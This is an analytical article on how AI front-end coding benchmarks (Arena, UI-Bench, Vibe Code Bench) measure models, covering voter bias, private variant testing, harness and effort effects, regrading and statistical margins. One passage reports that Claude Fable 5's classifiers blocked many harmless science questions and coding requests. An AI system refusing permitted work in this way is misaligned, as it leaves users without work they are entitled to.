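For *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) invited 194 people with experience in interface work, rather than the general public, to vote. Most were designers, web developers or researchers. The study compared ten app-building products, not bare models. Each product built a page or app for each of 30 client briefs written by GPT-5. The experts saw two results at a time and had to view both in full before choosing the one they would be more likely to deliver to a client. They could not declare a tie.

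| | Code Arena | Design Arena | UI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Users of the site | Users of the site | 194 invited professionals |
| Requests | Written by users | Written by users | 30 fixed briefs |
| Contestants | Models | Models, with a separate category for app-building products | Ten app-building products |
| Votes | One on two apps | Five, to put four results in order | Up to 90 forced choices per expert |
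| Rating method | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry | TrueSkill |

TrueSkill, a relative of Bradley-Terry, estimates each contestant's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every contest. After 4,075 votes on results from August 2025, the product Orchids came first with 30.1 points and won 67.5% of its contests. Figma Make followed with 27.5 points and 57.1%, and Replit came last with 21.0 points and 38.9%.

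Orchids' lead is probably real, because the products took part in about 815 contests each on average, enough to measure a win rate to within 3 or 4 percentage points. Its published 95% interval, from 26.6 to 33.6, overlaps with those of seven of the nine other products, but the published intervals may describe the uncertainty for a single brief and not for the average of all 30. Figma Make's second place is harder to interpret, because its 500-character limit forced Jung and colleagues to shorten the briefs they gave it.

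Several of the products probably used the same underlying models, so the spread must come partly from their instructions, templates and image libraries. UI-Bench is therefore better evidence about harnesses than about models. It is designed to measure visual craft on desktop screens, not loading time, accessibility or code quality. Jung and colleagues also warn that experts' taste matches that of ordinary users only moderately.

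### Whether voters notice hidden faults

Surge AI argues that Arena's voters reward whatever looks impressive. The company supplies data for AI development and sells an alternative to volunteer voters, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. It reviewed 500 votes from Arena's text leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer confidently made the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one.

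Users can't easily check a historical claim in a chat, but they will quickly notice if the "Add expense" button on a web page does nothing. Ties are less common in WebDev Arena than in text comparisons (26% against 35%), and Arena concluded from this that web apps are easier to tell apart.

Voters are less likely to notice faults that take time or special knowledge to find. Suppose one bill-splitting app has a lively design but loses a cent whenever three people share 100 euros, and another is plain but correct. A user who tests them only with a 90-euro dinner for three will see correct debts in both and may well choose the lively one. Few voters will reload the page, try it with a screen reader or read the code. Li and colleagues found that even professionals using their own judgement often disagreed with the voters.

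Arena does have quality control, although Surge AI also complains that it has none. Since September 2025, Arena has discarded the votes of users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. It also removes conversations in which a user tries to get a model to reveal its name; these account for less than 4% of votes. Such filters can catch someone who clicks at random, but not an honest voter who misses a fault because they never think to reload the page. Workflow tests like those in Vibe Code Bench are a better way to find such faults.

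### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters are volunteers, including AI enthusiasts, students, researchers and developers, according to its *FAQ*. They may not want the same things as people who pay for websites. In WebDev Arena, 12.1% of requests were for games and 11.6% were for copies of existing sites. A restaurant owner who needs a booking page, or a clerk who will use the same form all day, might judge the same apps differently.

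However, the requests come from people who wanted to see the result, while people who design a fixed benchmark have to guess what users want. Readers can also use the category rankings to ignore the games. The test with repeated requests removed eases concerns about the tasks but does little to ease concerns about the voters, since both sets of votes came from the same kind of people.

UI-Bench avoids self-selected requests but introduces other biases. A language model wrote its briefs, and 89% of its experts had never used an AI tool to build a website or app. Comparing the votes of Arena's users with those of a representative sample on the same pairs of apps would show how much the results depend on who votes.

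### Testing many variants in private

AI companies can enter unreleased models in Arena under code names. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, each model stays until it has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000) or the company withdraws it. Arena then removes the model and gives the company the results privately. If the company later releases the model, its score can appear on the public board.

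Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies distort the rankings when they test many private variants of a model and release only the one with the best score. That score will on average be too high, because part of what made it the best was luck. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the text leaderboard between January and March 2025, before Meta released Llama 4. Some of them work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

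To demonstrate the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

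LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that every company may test as many variants as Arena has room for, that the scores of the identical copies lie within each other's margins of error, and that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that the simulation did not use the Bradley-Terry model. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes come in after the release.

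A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for identical variants. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the top-scoring of 50 identical variants will on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. With 10 variants and 2,000 votes each, the gain would be about 12 points, which is small but enough to have lifted a model from sixth to third place on the front-end board of 29 November 2026.

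Real variants are not identical, however, and the two sides disagree most about the gain from choosing the best one. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best variant would then be about 40 points above the average, and new votes would not remove that lead. LMArena considers such a gain legitimate because the developer has found a model that people like better. Singh and colleagues see it as fitting a model to the tastes of one website's users. Which view is right depends on whether the variant is also better in ordinary use, which Arena's votes cannot show. Willison found LMArena's first replies disappointing because they did not address the incentive to test dozens of variants and publish only the best score.

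In April 2025, Meta gave critics a clear example. It had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to please human voters, not the version people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the downloadable version to the board and changed its rules. Its April 2026 policy requires a company that wants a score published at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

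Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the scores of such models as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This helps correct lucky early scores, but it doesn't stop companies from choosing the best of several variants. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per company at a time. Arena's published policy still allows several variants per company and keeps their scores private.

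The count of 27 variants is for chatbots, so it doesn't show how many variants companies test on the front-end board. But the same policy covers both boards, and new front-end models have relatively few votes, so luck can have a larger effect there.

### Income from the companies on the board

Arena earns money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the AI companies it ranks. When it introduced tests of apps with databases, Arena advertised them to those companies as a source of data for training their next models. These sales give Arena a reason to keep its largest customers happy, and could also give those customers an advantage in the rankings.

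Singh and colleagues tested how much such data might help by training a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena examples. The model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps with prompts like Arena's, but it remains uncertain how much the data would help in real votes.

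The paper also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the text leaderboard, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of these. Appearing more often does not in itself raise a model's score, but it makes the score more precise and gives the company more data.

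LMArena states that it treats all models the same, whoever made them. Outsiders can check part of this claim because LMArena has published samples of votes and Arena-Rank, the code that calculates its rankings. However, LMArena releases only some of its votes, and it decides which ones to filter out and how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues document unequal testing and data, but not scores that changed in return for payment. An outside audit of all the votes would be stronger evidence than LMArena's own statement.

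### Pages that all look alike

Pairwise votes also don't measure how often a model repeats the same design across sites, and better voters or stricter rules would not fix this. Suppose a model uses the same rounded cards and large blue button for a bill-splitting app, a bakery and a law firm. Each page may look clean and win its vote. The person judging the bakery's page never sees the law firm's, so the repetition doesn't lower the model's ranking, although someone who visits many such sites would soon tire of them.

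Jung and colleagues noticed this kind of sameness in UI-Bench. The weaker products tended towards generic templates, with the same blue buttons and card grids on several sites, while the better ones had more distinctive type, colours and images. This suggests that experts prefer a distinctive page when it is paired with a generic one. But the pattern is only the researchers' impression, and the generic pages may have lost for other reasons, such as broken controls.

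If both models in a pair produce the same generic look, voters choose between them on other grounds, and neither model loses points for being generic. A whole generation of models could therefore grow more alike while the gaps between their scores stayed the same. Measuring sameness would require comparing the pages that one model makes for many different requests, ideally against sites that human designers made for the same clients.

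## Comparing scores from different model releases

The difference between a new model's score and the one its predecessor got at launch may come partly from new opponents, a stricter grader, a different harness or effort setting, or luck. Some of these effects are as large as the gaps between neighbouring releases, yet people often treat the difference as progress.

### Arena scores move after release

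A model's Arena score can change even when the model does not. GPT-6 Astra at max effort fell from 1786 points on the front-end board in mid-October 2026 to 1764 six weeks later. Kimi K3 fell from 1679 in July, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* (The Decoder), to 1658 in late November.

In December 2025, for example, an OpenAI model held second place on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025). On 16 December it had 1,646 votes and a score of 1485. By 29 December its score had fallen to 1480, though it had received only one more vote, which could hardly have moved the score by half a point. The other four models in the top five had also lost 5 to 11 points, and a new model from Z.ai had joined just below them.

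This happens because Arena fits all the scores together. If models that the OpenAI model had beaten start losing to a new model, the software lowers their scores and the scores of any model that beat them. If every score drops by 5 points, the models' chances of beating each other stay the same.

GPT-6 Astra's fall was different, because most of the field stayed where it was. These are the scores that ITHome reported for 12–18 October and ITHome for 23–29 November:

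| Model and effort setting | October | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1813 ±15 | 1820 ±11 | +7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1786 ±11 | 1764 ±8 | −22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (xHigh) | 1774 ±15 | 1773 ±9 | −1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | 1755 ±15 | 1745 ±9 | −10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (0902) | 1674 ±8 | 1673 ±6 | −1 |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 1654 ±6 | 1658 ±6 | +4 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 1637 ±10 | 1637 ±7 | 0 |

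GPT-6 Astra's fall is probably too large for a lucky start on few votes to explain. The model had 5,189 votes in October and 9,541 in November. To bring the overall score to 1764, the 4,352 new votes alone must correspond to a score of about 1738, which is 48 points below the October score. The margin of error for the difference between two batches of that size is about 16 points.

In the newer votes, the model may have faced opponents that are harder for it in particular. The method can miss this because it assumes a single scale of quality, which real preferences don't always fit. People may also have asked for different pages, or OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model. The scores alone cannot show which of these happened.

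Arena also changes which votes it counts. Since March 2026, it has run an experiment that turns a tenth of ordinary chats into contests between two random models. The requests in these chats tend to be longer and harder. Arena has counted the votes from them since 12 May, and it warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the older ones. It gave no separate figures for web pages, so the effect on the front-end board is unknown. A model's vote count can also fall, as the original Qwen 3.8 Max's did from 3,446 in October to 3,351 in November.

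Claude Fable 5's scores of 1654 points on 19 June 2026 and 1631 a month later come from different votes, so the drop is not clearly another case of drift. The model had entered the board at 1665, as Doroshenko (2026) recorded in *AI Benchmark Digest* on 11 June. On 12 June, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend it for all users, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates its return to 1 July. On 12 July, Arena recalculated the model's front-end score using only votes cast since 1 July.

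Claude Fable 5 also returned with a new classifier, a program that screens requests and passes suspicious ones to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says it also catches more harmless coding requests than before, so some of the July votes may have gone to pages that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote. The 23-point fall combines any effect of this rerouting with the effects of new opponents and chance.

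It is safest to compare two models within one snapshot of the board. In mid-October, Gemini 4 Argon (High) had 1678 and Kimi K3 had 1654, a lead of 24 points with a margin of error of about 16. Comparing Gemini 4 Argon's October score with Kimi K3's July score of 1679 would hide that lead. Even a gap within one snapshot needs a date, because gaps change over time. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Kimi K3 shrank from 132 to 106 points in six weeks.

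### When the grading rule changes

Vibe Code Bench scores do not depend on opponents, so they stay the same as long as the test does. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 61.77% in March 2026 and had the same score on Vals AI's leaderboard of 11 November. On 23 November, Vals AI released version 1.1.1 and regraded the existing apps with a second judge and a stricter rule that every substep must succeed.

Under this rule, the bill-splitting app's score drops from 90% to 70%, though its code is unchanged, because two of its ten workflows each contain one failed substep. A newer app that scores 80% under the new rule is better, but it would look worse if compared with the bill-splitting app's old score of 90%.

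The new rule can also change the order of two models. Suppose another model builds an app with nine perfect workflows and one in which nothing works. This app scores the same 90% as the first app under the old rule, and it still scores 90% under the new one.

Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 93.77% on 11 November, gives a rough idea of how much the rule could lower a leading model's score. If every workflow had ten substeps and each succeeded independently with the same probability q, the share of workflows passing under the old rule would be q¹⁰ + 10q⁹(1 − q), which equals 93.77% when q is about 0.958. At that value of q, only about 65% of workflows (q¹⁰) would have no failures.

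A fall of nearly 30 points is probably an overestimate, because failures tend to cluster in workflows that had already failed under the old rule. The second judge could raise or lower scores, depending on whether it mostly overturns wrong failures or finds missed faults. Even so, the calculation shows that a model scoring in the 60s or 70s under version 1.1.1 might have scored over 90% a few weeks earlier.

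Vals AI's figures for Claude Fable 5 on other tests show how much a scoring rule can change a published result. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that the model's first classifiers blocked many science questions. Vals AI published one set of scores in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and another in which they counted as failures. Counting them as failures lowered the average over Vals AI's benchmarks only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th.

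Regrading old outputs has an advantage over rerunning the whole test, because any change in the scores must come from the grading. When Vals AI introduced version 1.1 in February 2026, it clarified the specifications, gave the testing agent better tools for things like date pickers, and had every model build its apps from scratch. The new scores were comparable with one another, but a change in a model's score between versions 1.0 and 1.1 could have come from the clearer specifications, the better testing tools or chance differences between builds.

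### Harness, effort and cost

Two entries with similar names can be quite different systems. Arena has listed "gpt-5.3-codex (codex-harness)", where the first "codex" is part of the model's name and the second refers to OpenAI's harness. Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen 3.8 Max 0902 are two versions of one model. Voters rated them almost equally in November, at 1671 and 1673 points, but on Vibe Code Bench Qwen 3.8 Max scored 64.70% and the 0902 version scored 77.14%.

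The same board has several models in more than one harness:

| Model | Harness | Score, version 1.1 | Cost per app | Time per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenHands | 82.72% | $26.88 | 76 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 77.48% | $6.86 | 19 min |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 69.85% | $16.66 | 32 min |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 67.39% | $5.93 | 20 min |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 58.19% | $3.63 | 12 min |
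| GPT-5.4 | OpenHands (xhigh effort) | 67.42% | $10.69 | 86 min |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 48.47% | $7.51 | 18 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 55.77% | $7.35 | 50 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenHands | 51.48% | $5.91 | 26 min |

GPT-5.5 outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.4, by 2 points when both ran in OpenHands and by 10 when both ran in Codex. But GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 9 points below GPT-5.4 in OpenHands.

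For all four models, the run that cost more and took longer also scored higher. Some of the apparent harness advantage may therefore come from more work on each app. Separating the two effects would require runs with the same budget in each harness, or at least the same effort setting. The board lists the effort setting for only one of these entries.

Effort also has a large effect on Arena scores. On the October board, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1774 points at xHigh and 1715 at High. The 59-point gap means the model at xHigh would win about 58% of votes against itself at High. Claude Fable 5.1 had 1744 points at Max, so Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked above it at xHigh and below it at High. More effort doesn't always help this much. When Gemini 4 Neon's xHigh entry appeared in November, it shared fifth place with the model's High entry.

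The settings can also differ between boards. Claude Fable 5.2 ran at xHigh on the front-end board but at Max on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers coding work in general and has its own scale. Claude Opus 5.5 ran at Max on both. Claude Fable 5.2 led by only 2 points on the front-end board and by 107 on the index, but because its setting changed, these scores are not enough to conclude that its advantage lies outside web pages.

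A harness can also change while keeping the same name. Snorkel AI lists two runs of GPT-6 Astra in Codex on a benchmark of how code quality declines in projects that AI works on. The model fully solved 32 of 196 stages at $3.87 each at xHigh effort, and 29 at $1.33 each at medium effort. The two runs also used different versions of Codex, so effort alone may not explain the differences in score and price. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* carries a notice that Epoch substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026. Without such a notice, readers could mistake a better harness for a better model.

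Cost can be the clearest improvement in a new release. On 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.77% on Vibe Code Bench at $22.13 per app, and the original Claude Fable 5 scored 90.35% at $41.71. The 3.4-point difference may be chance, but the cost per app fell by nearly half. Token prices fell by only a fifth, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, so most of the saving must come from how the newer model used tokens.

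### How large a difference chance can produce

Suppose voters compare bill-splitting apps by two models of equal quality. Each model should win half of the decisive votes (those that are not ties), but in any real sample one of them will be ahead. For a true share p and n votes, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting p to 0.5 and the margin to 0.05 gives

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385.

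If a model wins 55% of 385 decisive votes, its true win rate could be anywhere from 50% to 60%, so its lead is barely distinguishable from luck. If 26% of votes are ties, as in WebDev Arena, it takes about 520 votes to get 385 decisive ones. Halving the five-point margin of error requires four times as many votes.

Arena's published margins are consistent with this. On its 24 February 2026 leaderboard for plain HTML pages, the top two models had 419 and 367 votes, with margins of ±33 and ±34 points. Between evenly matched models, a difference of 33 or 34 points corresponds to just under 5 percentage points in win rate.

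Some gaps are too small to confirm with any realistic number of votes. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were 2 points apart in November 2026, so the higher-rated model would be expected to win 50.3% of decisive votes between them. Reducing the margin of error to the size of that lead would take about 116,000 such votes. The whole front-end board, with 90 models, had 391,241 votes in June.

For Vibe Code Bench, the relevant sample is the 50 apps. Tran and colleagues report scores of 61.77 ± 4.71 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 57.57 ± 4.37 for Claude Opus 4.6. The ± values are standard errors, whereas Arena publishes 95% margins, which are about twice as wide. The models differ by 4.20 points. If their errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be √(4.71² + 4.37²) = 6.4 points and the 95% interval would run from about −8 to +17, so the data would be compatible with either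 model being better.

But the errors are not independent, because both models built the same 50 apps. Much of each standard error reflects the fact that some apps are easy and others hard, which affects both models alike. A paired comparison removes this by subtracting the scores app by app. Here are invented scores for two models on five apps:

| App | New model | Old model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
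| Habit tracker | 100% | 96% | 4 |
| Bill splitter | 90% | 84% | 6 |
| Parking finder | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Purchase approvals | 40% | 34% | 6 |
| Online shop | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Mean | 62% | 57% | 5 |

The new model did better by about the same amount every time, so the average difference in the last column, 5 points, has a standard error of only 0.45. Treating the two columns of scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 23.5 points for the difference, which makes the same lead look indistinguishable from noise.

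The standard error of the difference is √(a² + b² − 2rab), where a and b are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores across the apps. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, this standard error would be 4.5 points with a correlation of 0.5 and 2.9 points with a correlation of 0.8. The lead of 4.20 points would be statistically significant only if the correlation were at least about 0.9. That is unlikely, since even one model's scores vary a good deal when it builds the same app again. The result is best read as a tie, though an exact calculation would require both models' scores for each app.

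The lead also depends heavily on the 12 apps for personal use, where GPT-5.3-Codex was 20 points ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead by about 1 point on the other 38. A test set with fewer personal apps could have reversed the models' order, and a paired comparison on these 50 apps wouldn't show that.

### Saturation and contamination

By 11 November 2026, Vibe Code Bench was close to saturation under its old rule. Seven models scored above 90%, all within 3.5 points of one another, and another 28 scored between 80% and 90%. With 50 apps, a score of 90% can have a standard error of up to about 4 points. The error is largest when the failures are concentrated in a few very bad apps, and Vals AI notes that even the leading model had some very bad apps. The order of the top seven is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

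Grading errors also matter more among high-scoring models. In the March study, the evaluator disagreed with human testers on about one substep in seven. A few wrong verdicts hardly change the position of a model that fails 40% of workflows, but wrong verdicts could explain much of the gap between a model that fails 6% and its rivals.

A stricter rule lets the best models' scores differ again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Arena has no fixed maximum score, because a model can always win more votes against the others. But if both apps in most pairs become good enough for what voters try, more votes will end in ties or depend on taste, and improvements in rarely used functions won't show up in the scores.

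Contamination means that test material appeared in a model's training data. It matters especially when comparing releases, because a newer model usually has newer training data, which is more likely to include the test. Scores on a contaminated benchmark can therefore rise steadily even if the models' ability stays the same.

Tran and colleagues published the apps that models built for their March 2026 paper, along with full records of how the models built them. This lets outsiders check the results, but a later model may have trained on those files. It could have learned which features such apps need, even though these tasks, unlike multiple-choice questions, have no single right answer to memorise. That could raise its score, because missing features were the most common reason workflows failed in March. There is no direct evidence that this has raised any model's score.

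A model can also find the answers during a test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes blocking access to GitHub, the site where programmers share code, while models repair software from public projects. Vibe Code Bench lets models browse the web for documentation, and the published apps are on GitHub. In March, fewer than one in five models used the search tool, but those tests took place before the apps were public.

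Keeping tasks private helps only if the evaluator can run a model without handing the tasks over to its developer. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to use its private tasks on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

Vibe Code Bench has 50 validation tasks that could help detect contamination. Vals AI keeps them private, and they are separate from the 50 test tasks whose apps are public. If newer models have gained from the published files, their scores should have risen more on the test tasks than on the validation tasks. Equal gains on both would suggest that the models have become better at building apps, provided the validation tasks have not leaked too.

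## How measured ability changed from December 2024 to December 2026

Public votes give the longest record of front-end ability, but scores from its two parts can't be compared. WebDev Arena tested pages built in one shot, while Code Arena tests pages built agentically. Arena switched its leaderboard to Code Arena on 12 November 2025 and restarted the scores, so the 156-point difference between 1363 on the old board and 1519 on the new one doesn't measure improvement. Tests with one fixed grader cover less time but allow firmer comparisons between releases.

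### WebDev Arena and the releases of 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led WebDev Arena by a wide margin when it opened. Willison recorded 1213 points for it in December 2024 and 1017 for the next model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook it soon after its release in February 2025. These are some of the scores that Arena published early that year, with the share of votes each model could expect against GPT-4o:

| Model | Arena score, early 2025 | Expected share against GPT-4o |
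|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1363 | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1246 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1205 | 80% |
| o3-mini (High) | 1146 | 74% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 964 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 812 | 29% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet led its predecessor by 117 points, which means it would win about 66% of votes between the two. The lead is still 102 points when Arena removes repeated requests, so the sample requests on the opening page account for little of it.

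Front-end ability had become a selling point by then. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it named front-end development as one of the areas that had improved most. In May 2025, Google announced that a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place on WebDev Arena, 147 points above the previous version. In August, OpenAI said that testers preferred GPT-5's front ends to those of the older o3 70% of the time. A 147-point lead also corresponds to 70% of votes, so the two reported gains are the same size, but Google's figure came from public votes and OpenAI's from an internal comparison.

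*UI2Code^N*, by Yang and colleagues, includes an outside comparison of these models. One judge model scored them all on rebuilding pages from screenshots in Design2Code and in a harder set of 115 real pages. In a further test, each model received a flawed version of a page alongside the target and had to improve it.

| Model | Design2Code | Harder real pages | Real pages improved after a look at the result |
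|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 21.7 | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 77.7 | 55.8 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 81.2 | 63.5 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 82.9 | 67.2 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5 | 68.7 | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 67.8 | 85% |

Most of the improvement in this table is between GPT-4o and the later models. Successive Claude releases differ by 2 to 8 points, and with 115 pages in the test, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The test does not isolate coding skill, because a model that interprets images poorly will also copy pages poorly. However, GPT-4o also did badly on WebDev Arena, where most requests were short texts.

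### Leaders on Code Arena

The table lists the leader of Arena's front-end board on eight dates, with the effort setting where Arena names one. The last column shows another model from the same board for comparison.

| Date | Leader | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 1519 ±13 | GPT-5.2 (High), 1486 |
| 12 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1567 ±17 | Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking), 1503 |
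| 5 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (thinking) | 1567 | Qwen 3.7 Max, 1537 |
| 19 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1654 | GLM-5.2 (Max), 1593 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1679 | Claude Fable 5, 1631 |
| 12–18 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1813 ±15 | GPT-6 Astra (Max), 1786 |
| 9–15 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | 1838 ±21 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), 1815 |
| 23–29 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | 1822 ±15 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), 1820 |

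Aigazine named the December leaders, and its scores match those on LMArena's board of 29 December. In February, two new Anthropic models led Arena's board, with scores of 1567 and 1560. They must be the ordinary and thinking versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena added on 6 and 9 February, though it is unclear which scored higher.

Anthropic held first place on every date except in July, when Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead the board, as The Decoder reported. Claude Opus 5 joined on 27 July, and according to 0dev's *Claude Opus 5 with Max Reasoning Tops LMSYS Arena Leaderboards*, it immediately took first place at max effort. 0dev is an obscure site, but the October board also shows Claude Opus 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 37 points.

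If scores from the two dates are comparable, the rise from 1519 to 1822 means that the latest leader would win 85% of votes against the leader of December 2025. Scores drift as the rating pool changes, so it is safer to compare successive leaders with one fixed opponent. On Arena's board of 19 June, Claude Fable 5 was 61 points ahead of GLM-5.2, which corresponds to an expected 59% of votes against it. In mid-October, Claude Opus 5.5 was 210 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the board that ITHome reported, which corresponds to 77%, a large gain for four months.

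The identical scores of 1567 points in February and early June are harder to interpret, because the board grew from 41 models to 85 in between and the June score may represent a better model. The jump that followed was certainly real, because Claude Fable 5 entered almost 90 points above the previous leader while the five other models that Arena highlighted on both June dates moved by between −23 and +5 points.

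The top of the Arena leaderboard has hardly changed since Claude Opus 5.5 was added on 23 September. Claude Fable 5.2 first led by 23 points, which ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) described as a clear advantage, but the margin of error on the difference was 24 points because the new model had only 1,215 votes. A week later ITHome reported a lead of 5 points, and by 29 November it had fallen to 2. Arena has since added two more Chinese models, GLM-5.4 on 2 December and MiniMax-M4 on 3 December, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

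### Successive releases on Vibe Code Bench

Regrading gave Vibe Code Bench what the Arena boards lack, a single standard for old and new models. On 3 December 2026, Vals AI's board for version 1.1.1 had 53 models, all in the OpenHands harness. It gives no effort settings. The table shows nine series with at least two releases on the board:

| Series | Scores, oldest release first | Cost per app |
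|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 75.3%, 78.7%, 83.5% | $41.71, $33.37, $22.13 |
| Claude Opus 5, 5.5 | 70.4%, 78.5% | $33.88, $35.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 6.2 Astra | 77.5%, 78.6% | $38.51, $7.92 |
| GPT-6 Sol, 6.1 Sol, 6.2 Sol | 71.6%, 75.1%, 79.5% | $26.36, $6.23, $3.23 |
| Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro | 68.5%, 71.5% | $10.01, $7.49 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max 0902, Qwen 4 Max | 64.2%, 74.1% | $11.67, $41.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, its 1017 version | 67.4%, 74.6% | $0.41, $0.58 |
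| Hy4 Preview, Hy4 | 61.7%, 68.9% | $2.18, $2.39 |
| Inkling Small, Inkling 2 Small | 11.1%, 66.8% | $0.43, $1.90 |

With 50 apps per model, a gain of 3 or 4 points between releases is weak evidence of improvement by itself. But all eleven changes in the table are gains, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times if new releases were no better than old ones.

The stricter rule also increased Claude Fable 5.2's lead over Claude Fable 5 from 3.4 points to 8.2 on the same apps, probably because more of the older model's passes had depended on the old rule's allowance for one failed substep in ten. Much of the recent progress may therefore consist of fixing the last fault in functions that already mostly worked. Even at a pass rate of 83.5%, a bill-splitting app with ten workflows would on average have one or two that fail somewhere.

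### Where votes and tests disagree

Nineteen models have both a score on Vals AI's board and a score that ITHome reported from Arena's front-end board of 29 November. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.84, which is high for measures that differ so much. Among Arena's top ten, it is about 0.6.

Gains from one release to the next can be compared as well. The Arena gaps below all come from boards that include both models:

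| Release step | Arena gap | Expected share for the newer model | Change on Vibe Code Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | +122 (October) | 67% | +8.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | +96 (mid-November) | 63% | +4.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max 0902 to Qwen 4 Max | +79 (late November) | 61% | +9.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol to 6.1 Sol | +67 (October) | 60% | +3.5 |
| Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro | +25 (late November) | 54% | +3.0 |
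| GPT-6.1 Sol to 6.2 Sol | +10 (late November) | 51% | +4.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra to 6.2 Astra | −3 (late November) | 50% | +1.0 |

Arena votes and test scores both show a large improvement in quality with Claude Opus 5.5 and almost none with GPT-6.2 Astra. They differ on how models from different companies compare. Claude Opus 5.5 ties for first place on Arena, but six models beat it on Vibe Code Bench. One of the six, GPT-6.2 Sol, beats it by a single point, yet voters would prefer Claude Opus 5.5's pages 59% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and Qwen 4 Max are within a point of each other on the tests but 93 points apart on Arena. In July, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 by 48 points on Arena, while Claude Fable 5 leads by 7 percentage points on the regraded tests.

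The most obvious possible explanation for the disagreement is that Vibe Code Bench does not grade how apps look. Its apps also depend on their back ends, and different harnesses and effort settings could explain some of the disagreement too.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones matters to people who want to keep their code on their own machines. On Arena it has swung back and forth:

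| Date | Leader | Best open-weight model | Gap | Leader's expected share |
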